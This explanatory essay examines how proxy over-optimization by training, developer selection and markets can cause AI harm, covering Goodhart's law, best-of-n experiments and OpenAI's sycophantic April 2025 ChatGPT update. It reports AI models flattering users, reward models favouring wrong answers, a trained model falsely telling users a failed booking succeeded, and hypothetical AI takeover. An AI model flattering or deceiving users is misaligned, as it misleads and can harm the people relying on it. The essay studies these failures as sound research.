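# Catastrophic AI risk from optimization by developers, training and markets rather than by the models themselves

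## What it means for the optimizing to happen outside the model

Developers set up procedures that generate many variants of a modern AI system, score them and keep the ones that score well, instead of writing the system's behaviour line by line. The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. For example, a user's thumbs-up stands in for a helpful answer, and time spent in an app stands in for customer satisfaction. Over-optimization occurs when a procedure pushes the proxy so far that the thing it stands in for stops improving or gets worse.

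Much of the literature on catastrophic AI risk concerns a model that itself pursues a goal, makes plans and resists people who get in the way. But training runs, product decisions and commercial competition also select for high scores, whether or not the resulting model has goals of its own. Could over-optimized proxies cause a catastrophe when only the process around the model is optimizing, as in scenarios of slow catastrophe where institutions drift toward whatever is easiest to measure?

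*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could endanger civilization, argues that such harm can be explained without hatred, emotion or conscious intention. A process can favour damaging actions simply because its criterion for choosing actions leaves out the damage. The paper qualifies this claim by noting that misuse, unreliable execution and organizational failure can cause harm in other ways, and that a system trained with rewards does not necessarily maximize reward once in use.

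### Optimizers and the things they shape

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The paper's counterexample is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search. The cap is an artifact optimized by its designer, who searched through possible tools for one that would hold the water. The paper similarly says that training reduces the error of a neural network that classifies images, but that the finished classifier generally does not search for anything.

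A looser definition, which counts a system as an optimizer of any quantity that would be much lower without it, would wrongly make the human liver an optimizer of its owner's bank balance. Removing the liver would lower the balance because the owner would die and stop earning. With the rest of the body held fixed, it is also hard to think of anything a liver could do that would make its owner much richer. But a liver clears toxins and makes proteins, and evolution, which favoured bodies that survive and reproduce, explains the link with income. The liver is a harder case than the cap because it is not a simple rigid object. A chatbot is complicated too, and its flattery might raise a company's usage figures much as a healthy liver raises income, without any calculation about usage inside the model.

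*Two Senses of "Optimizer"* (Skalse, 2019) distinguishes two meanings of the word that arguments about AI risk often conflate. The first is a program that solves an optimization problem, such as a solver for linear programs, which finds the highest value of a linear formula under linear constraints. The second is anything that systematically pushes its surroundings in a certain direction, as people do. A linear-program solver is an optimizer only in the first sense, because it computes answers without pushing the world in any particular direction. A very simple reinforcement learner, which looks up in a table the action that has produced the most reward so far, comes to steer its environment without running an internal optimization algorithm.

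Skalse's example of the confusion is a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom moves from software that searches very cleverly for a solution to software that acquires more computing hardware and eliminates people who might interrupt it, without explaining why clever search would lead to steering the world. Evan Hubinger replied in the comments that a solver will not usually rebuild itself into an agent, but that training can change it from outside, so a system that is a solver early in training may be an agent by the end. If so, an outer process can produce optimizing models as well as serve as an alternative explanation to them.

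Not everyone accepts that optimization should be defined by a system's internal structure. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objected that the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* leaves out thermostats and plants. A thermostat corrects the temperature without comparing options, and a plant achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings with no apparent internal target. Demski calls this control and distinguishes it from selection, which tries out candidates, scores each one and outputs the best. Demski thinks a controller without any internal search might still become severely misaligned, though not by planning a betrayal. In *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), Alex Flint moves further from internal structure, asking whether a whole physical system tends to move toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when disturbed. A model,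 the company that retrains it and the customers who react to it could together pass that test even if the model alone would fail it.

This disagreement may have no solution. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines the two main ways of testing for goals. Behavioural tests measure how well a system's actions can be predicted by assuming it is pursuing a goal. A mouse that heads steadily for the cheese in a maze passes. If the maze has no cheese, every route is equally good, so the test can't distinguish aimless wandering from perfect pursuit. With several mice that react to one another, the calculation becomes intractable. Mechanistic tests look for goals in a network's internal activity. Both approaches have difficulty distinguishing a goal from a slightly more specific one, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a margin. Rajcic and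 Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. If they are right, disputes over whether a model "really" has goals will tend to stall, but anyone with access to a developer's records can find out what the developer varied, measured and kept.

Many current models do act as agents. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents and general-purpose agents dominate the largest applications on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Anyone who blames the process alone for a harm therefore has to show that the harm does not depend on the models acting as agents.

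### Training, developers and markets

Developers, training and markets each optimize a commercial model from the outside, and each does so repeatedly. The repetition matters because, as Demski notes, a filter that runs once has limited power, and natural selection gets its strength from iteration.

| Loop | What varies | What someone measures | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses | A reward signal or other training score | Adjustments that make high-scoring responses likelier |
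| Developers | Candidate versions of a model or product | Benchmark results, human comparisons, tests on live users | The version that goes to launch |
| Market | Finished products and the firms behind them | Usage, spending, revenue, growth | Products that customers keep buying and firms that investors keep funding |

As OpenAI described in May 2025, the company gives a model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them with a set of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The choice of signals and their weights shape the model's behaviour. Each signal stands in for the true goal, which nobody observes directly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that developers assemble the reward from human annotations, labels by other AI models or automatic checks.

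The developer loop starts after a training run ends. OpenAI staff test many small changes to the training process separately, combine them into one updated model and evaluate that model for launch. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) documents a longer chain, in which a team produced 15 versions of a conversational model between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before launch and eight after it. The team measured engagement in A/B tests, which give different versions to random groups of users. It also judged the versions by how often people preferred their answers and by the scores of a reward model, a second model trained to predict human ratings. Engagement rose over the series, and the paper reports that quality and safety held up, so the loop can apparently improve what it measures without damaging everything else.

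Market selection is harder to interpret, but the evidence suggests that it acts more readily on model versions than on firms. Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%, according to figures that *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) draws from other surveys. These shares shifted even though companies mostly add suppliers and seldom replace them. Only 11% of enterprise teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a vendor they already used. On OpenRouter, where buyers are more sensitive to price and capability, a model version loses share inside each application that uses it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* predicts that enterprises with validated integrations will move more slowly than these buyers.

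The loops also feed into one another. If customers stay with products that please them, a developer has reason to test for return visits. If the developer uses those tests to decide what to launch, staff have reason to add a reward signal that predicts return visits. Market pressure can then affect the weights of a model that contains no representation of the market. The people involved do have goals and deliberately search for ways to meet them; the claim is only that the model need not do so.

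### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens with a bounty scheme in colonial Hanoi. In 1902 French officials, afraid of plague, paid residents for dead rats and later for rat tails alone. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but tailless rats soon appeared in the city, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some people farmed rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their rats and the population surged. These people gamed the measure on purpose, but John and colleagues argue that the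 same kind of failure can occur without intent. The things under selection "need not be human or conscious", or even active. They only need to have more than one way of producing a high score, and feedback must be able to influence which one they use. A language model meets both conditions, regardless of its other properties.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can fail to achieve the true goal, and Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates each with basketball. In the regressional variant, the proxy M equals the true goal G plus random error, so selecting for high M also selects for high error. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a candidate's expected G is half its M. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably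 play worse than the best player, who is 6 feet 3. In the extremal variant, selection reaches values so unusual that the proxy and the goal are no longer related in the same way. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11, needed leg braces to walk. In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a person who tries to grow taller by practising basketball, which improves their skill but not their height. In the adversarial variant, another party with different goals exploits the proxy, as aspiring professional players might by lying about their height.

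These mechanisms differ in where the optimizing has to happen. Regressional and extremal effects require only selection on an imperfect measure, so they can affect an object that does no optimizing, such as a bottle cap. Causal effects require someone to intervene. They cannot arise when a developer only picks among finished models by their test results, because picking a model does not change how it performs. Only adversarial effects require a second party with goals. That party may be the model, as in Garrabrant's example of an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. It may also be a spammer or a rival firm, so an adversarial failure is not in itself evidence that the model is optimizing.

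The variants also differ in severity. Garrabrant calls the regressional variant by far the most benign, because the candidate with the highest proxy value is still the best bet. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply, denies that this variant is an instance of Goodhart's law. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the effect of harder optimization depends on whether the goal or the proxy's error has the heavier tail, meaning more common extreme values. If the goal does, further optimization remains useful. As the error's tail grows heavier by comparison, optimization becomes useless and then harmful.

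### Disappointed developers and harmed outsiders

John and colleagues use "proxy failure" for any divergence between a proxy and its goal. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) reserves it for cases where increasing the proxy eventually makes the true goal worse off, and examines theorems about when that must happen. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its publication count. Research improves at first, but then members publish many variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. The stricter sense is the one that matters for catastrophe, because a proxy that merely stops helping leaves people no worse off than before.

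A department in this position has failed by its own standards, but optimization also does plenty of harm when the people using it get what they want. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which a system serves the goals of its operator, from social alignment, in which it serves the goals of society, including everyone the system affects. They give the example of two invented developers, Ted and Mark. Ted builds a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the data to make it fair, but the program picks up names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, and its decisions are still biased. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximize engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarization, and changes nothing. Ted's program fails to do what he wanted, whereas Mark's system does what he wanted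 and harms other people.

Ted has good reason to fix his program, and competition adds to the pressure. In a University of Bonn interview (2023) about the proxy failure paper, the researchers point out that a firm would not survive in the market if faulty performance indicators led it to make unusable products, and that managers know this. Mark faces no such pressure because his product works. Korinek and Balwit therefore look to more robust implementation for failures of direct alignment, and to norms and regulation where the operator's interests conflict with society's.

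Whether a harm counts as harm to outsiders or as a proxy failure depends on whose goal one takes as the true one. John and colleagues treat a whole market as a system that selects for profit as a proxy for its goal of prosperity and wellbeing. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics*, argues that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors. Judged by Mark's goals, polarization is harm to outsiders. But for a society that lets profit decide which products survive because it assumes profitable products leave people better off, the same polarization is a proxy failure, and no single firm is responsible for noticing it.

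## Choosing the best of many answers from one fixed model

Best-of-n sampling, a common way to get better answers from a language model, generates n answers and picks the one that scores highest. Optimization is much easier to study here than in a market, which nobody can rerun with a little less competition to see whether people end up better off. Researchers can set the optimization pressure by choosing n, then measure how well the selected answers meet the true goal. The model never changes, so the results can't be due to anything it learns during the experiment.

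### The procedure and its measure of pressure

A language model builds its answers partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In best-of-n sampling, a developer has the model write n separate answers to one question. A reward model then scores each answer, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, selection can only return answers the model could have written anyway. But it can make rare answers common. An answer the model writes once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of appearing in a batch of 1,000, and if the reward model overrates it, the user may well receive it.

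Most of the benefit comes from the first few answers. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that an answer selected from n beats a single fresh answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the reward model that selected it. That limit is 80% for n = 4 and 99.9% for n = 1,000.

Researchers usually measure the pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's answers with and without selection. To calculate it, they take the factor by which selection changed the probability of each answer, and average the logarithm of that factor over the answers that selection returns. The standard formula is

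KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If all possible answers are ranked by score, a single random answer is equally likely to land at any percentile u between 0 and 1. The best of n answers lands at u with density n·u^(n−1), so selection makes answers at that percentile n·u^(n−1) times as likely. Averaged over best-of-n answers, the logarithm of this factor is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the total is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

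For n = 4, the formula gives 1.386 − 0.75, or about 0.64. For n = 1,000, it gives 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9. A developer who samples 250 times as many answers therefore raises the KL only about ninefold.

Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a reward model scores 1 higher. For n = 4, the true KL is about 0.46. However large n is, the KL can't exceed ln 2, about 0.69, because selection can at most return 1 every time. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice in one batch, which is more plausible for long answers than for short ones.

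### The 2022 experiment

To find out when selection stops helping, researchers have to measure the true goal many times, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (weights), and defined the true goal as whatever it scored highly. They used its scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90% of those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A fixed language model then wrote answers, a proxy picked one, and the gold model scored the pick. The researchers set the average score without selection to zero.

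As n increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL, the gold score closely followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd).

Here α determines how fast the score rises at first, and β determines how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later. The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the score peaks at α²/(4β). The score falls back to zero at d = α/β. The table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for easy arithmetic rather than taken from the experiment.

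| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

With these values, a developer who samples 60,000 answers does barely better than one who samples four. The decline past the peak is gradual, though, and sampling about seven times as many answers as the peak number loses only 5% of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

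They also tried reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself on the proxy's scores. The best fit was R(d) = d(α − β ln d), with values of α and β different from those for selection. This curve also rises and then falls, peaking at d = e^(α/β − 1), but it can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning took much more KL than selection, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike. KL is therefore a good measure of optimization pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

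### Larger proxies and more data

Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and a smaller β, so they could withstand more selection. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. When the model writing the answers had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, it started out better and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

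Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 8,192 answers per question and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only about 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fits almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

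### Why the score falls

The simplest explanation is the regressional effect, which resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. But this effect alone doesn't explain a fall in the true score, because when errors are independent and normally distributed, choosing from more answers still raises it.

Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. A reward model learns from ordinary answers. Longer ones may usually be better, for instance, but heavy selection turns up answers unlike any in the training data, including very long ones, where the pattern no longer holds. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. This is good evidence that selection can over-optimize a proxy without scheming by the model. Stronger models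 might behave differently, and the paper warns that its curves might not hold for models capable of such manipulation.

### Testing against correct answers

One objection is that the gold standard is itself a model. One question in the 2022 experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy picked "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored −0.34, and with n = 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which scored 0.55. Results for single questions are noisy, but most people would surely prefer the sponge to the pothole, even though the pothole got the higher gold score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

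*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions with known answers. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model chose one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose from 512 answers. Accuracy fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on a set of harder mathematics problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks.

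The reward model gave high scores to long, orderly solutions whether or not they were correct. One solution, to a problem about three people's laundry, showed every step but halved the wrong person's load and arrived at 50 pounds instead of 100. The reward model scored it higher than 99.8% of the answers. The model that wrote it had no access to the scores and had simply made a mistake.

### When more selection does no harm

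If the developer can check answers perfectly, generating more of them never makes the result worse. If a model answers correctly with probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer among n is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which rises with n. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 10% of the time on one attempt and 99.5% of the time with 50. With imperfect reward models, accuracy levels off or falls beyond roughly 64 to 256 attempts, according to the same survey.

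An imperfect proxy need not make the true score fall either. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, the average true score has at most one turning point as n increases. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The abstract calls the rise and fall "inevitable", but the theorem also allows a steady rise.

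Aouad and colleagues describe a theoretical proxy that scores each answer at its expected true score given the comparison data. Selecting on this proxy eventually stops helping, but it does not make the expected result worse. If the data contain no information about an answer, it gets an average score, so a strange answer can't win just because nobody has tested it. Real reward models, by contrast, can give extreme scores that have no basis in the data. The harm depends partly on how often these extreme errors occur.

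How well best-of-n performs also depends on how success is measured. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n is as good as any method, up to a constant factor, when the goal is to beat a rival answer as often as possible. The result does not extend to the answers' average quality, where one terrible choice can outweigh many slight improvements.

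### Stopping before the peak

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of n as a trade-off. Its bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a better policy has two parts. One part shrinks roughly as 1/n, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows as ε√n, where ε is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second part is, ignoring constants, 0.1 for n = 100 and 1 for n = 10,000. Huang and colleagues also construct worst cases in which the loss is about this large. A reward model with the same average error may do much better in other cases.

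The simplest remedy is to choose a smaller n. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds the best n, but it needs a sample of answers with true scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance. The experiments don't refute this, because the researchers who located a peak could all measure the true goal or had a model standing in for it. A developer who can measure only the proxy would see its score go up and have no obvious reason to stop.

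Other remedies change how the answer is chosen. Huang and colleagues accept answers at random, with a probability that depends on how far the score exceeds a threshold, so that one rare answer with a huge score is not chosen every time. The method's guarantee does not get worse as n grows, although performance can still fall from an early peak to the guaranteed level. Yu and colleagues consider this too conservative in practice, so they train a second network on typical answers, use it to detect unfamiliar ones, and subtract a penalty from their scores. On GSM8K, accuracy then peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the combined score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Choosing by the penalty alone did best there, with 22.1% at n = 512, so including the reward model's score made the choices worse.

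In all of these experiments, the harm is that the developer gets a worse answer than it could have had, and it can undo this by sampling fewer answers. This is far from catastrophic, but the same arithmetic applies to any set of candidates, including several versions of a model that a company tests before entering the best one on a leaderboard. When the candidates are finished products, the harm can reach many people before anyone measures it, and competition may make it difficult for a company to select less aggressively.

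## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI chose one of several finished updates to its chatbot, ChatGPT, partly because test users liked it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it because it was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

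OpenAI published a postmortem within a week, and reporters later interviewed dozens of its current and former employees. Outsiders can therefore trace the role of the proxy, user approval, from the training run to the launch, although the postmortem and the reporting differ in places.

### How approval entered the training

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reward signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's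 changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI did not publish the signals' relative weights, but invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If approval has 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each shift 20% of the weight toward approval could therefore pass separate tests but together make the flattering answer score higher. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where staff had also changed the model's memory of past conversations and given it fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment.

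A few days before the postmortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of teaching its models, so it is unclear how much of this use of feedback was new in April.

User approval had shaped GPT-4o well before then. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, drew on people who had worked on the model. It reported that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and that staff trained GPT-4o on a distillation of the users' choices, a method they called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. In effect, the choices trained a reward model, which engineers could then use to "max out the score", as one of these people put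 it.

Schechner and colleagues reported that early versions trained heavily in this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe. If this is right, the April signal added to an existing pressure.

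### The tests and the decision to launch

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it.

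That A/B test was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to get thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether it gets them by being useful or by flattering people. The test could therefore show that training had raised approval, but not whether approval still reflected usefulness.

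According to OpenAI, some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The company had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a more specific warning. Engineers had created many versions of the update, then narrowed them down to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the reporters that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack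 channel to discuss the sycophancy. This seems to contradict OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged it, unless the company meant only its formal tests. In both accounts, though, people had warned managers about the update, and managers released it because it had done well with users.

### The rollback and what OpenAI promised

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as expected, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

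In the postmortem, OpenAI promised to:

- approve model behaviour explicitly before each launch, and block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality even when A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing by experts;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model and comment on it before release;
- improve its automated evaluations and A/B tests, and check more closely whether models follow its rules for behaviour;
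- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

Most of these promises concern how OpenAI chooses a version to launch. The earlier statement also promised more personalization and changes to training, including more weight on long-term user satisfaction. Personalization may work against the other promises. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. OpenAI had also seen user memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

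The rollback did not remove the sycophancy. OpenAI said the restored version was more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, an update from late March that was also sycophantic. They report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

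The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The crises it describes occurred across the spring and summer, but HH was the default for only a few days, so it can't account for most of them. A tendency shared by several versions of GPT-4o fits better.

How much the chatbot contributed is less certain, because case reports don't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI and others regard the question as open. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but some of them would have had these symptoms without ChatGPT.

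### GPT-4o's return and retirement

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Many customers found it cold, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, reports that in October Altman promised a version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o.

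In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered similar warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people liked it. Only customers paying at least $20 a month could use the model, and they had to select it in a submenu for every new chat, the Journal noted in an article that To Vima republished. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had also said internally that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm, a reason the announcement did not include. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own customized chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

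### Where the optimizing took place

Training did most of the work, because it changed the model's answers directly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized form of training on human feedback. Each answer's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β is the optimization pressure. Suppose a model flatters users in 10% of its answers, and flattering answers always earn one point more than candid ones. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by 2.7, and its share rises to 23%. With β = 3, it rises to 69%. If flattery earned one point less, the same formula would make it rarer.

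Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user held a mistaken belief. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. The experiment used public reward models, so it can't be used to determine how often OpenAI's reward signals scored flattery higher, but it confirms that optimization can increase or reduce sycophancy depending on which answers the reward model scores higher.

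People who rate answers may have only a slight preference for agreement. In three large sets of human ratings, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The margin was often largest where the user was right. This weakens the idea that people simply reward flattery, although strong optimization can turn a slight preference into a marked change in a model's behaviour. On mistaken moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points among users voting on an open website, compared with −2.3 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. OpenAI's comparisons also came from ordinary users, so they may have had more of this bias than ratings collected in other ways.

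Choosing HH was a second stage of selection, but a weak one compared with the best-of-n experiments, because OpenAI picked from only a handful of candidates. Training had already made HH flattering, and choosing it meant that all users got it. Return visits may not have been decisive, because users also preferred HH's answers, and OpenAI might have chosen it without the data on return visits.

OpenAI's tracking of return visits dates back to early 2023, when the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial at the time. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure. OpenAI's spokesperson defended its use by saying that people return to a product they find useful.

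That is often true, but a late 2024 study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives reason for doubt. Among 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them feel worse, or people who already felt bad may have used it more. In both cases, frequent use is weak evidence that someone is doing well.

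The pressure to grow continued after the incident. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Schechner and colleagues. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told them that such signals had produced a "wow" bump in daily users. OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review and safety systems, and that it had adjusted training so that feedback would not have too much influence. These later targets would have given staff a reason to favour versions similar to the April update.

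### Whether the model had to want approval

Neither account depends on GPT-4o having wanted approval. Training made well-liked answers more likely, managers launched the version that users preferred, and executives wanted people to come back. OpenAI reported that the new system prompt reduced much of the harm before the rollback began. That is more consistent with the flattery being a habit than a goal the model was protecting, although a model that wanted to please might also have followed the new instructions.

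It is still reasonable to think that training can instill more than a habit. A model that has to please many people might do best by working out what each of them wants to hear. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book tickets for users, but the booking tool failed and the users could not see the error. After training, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

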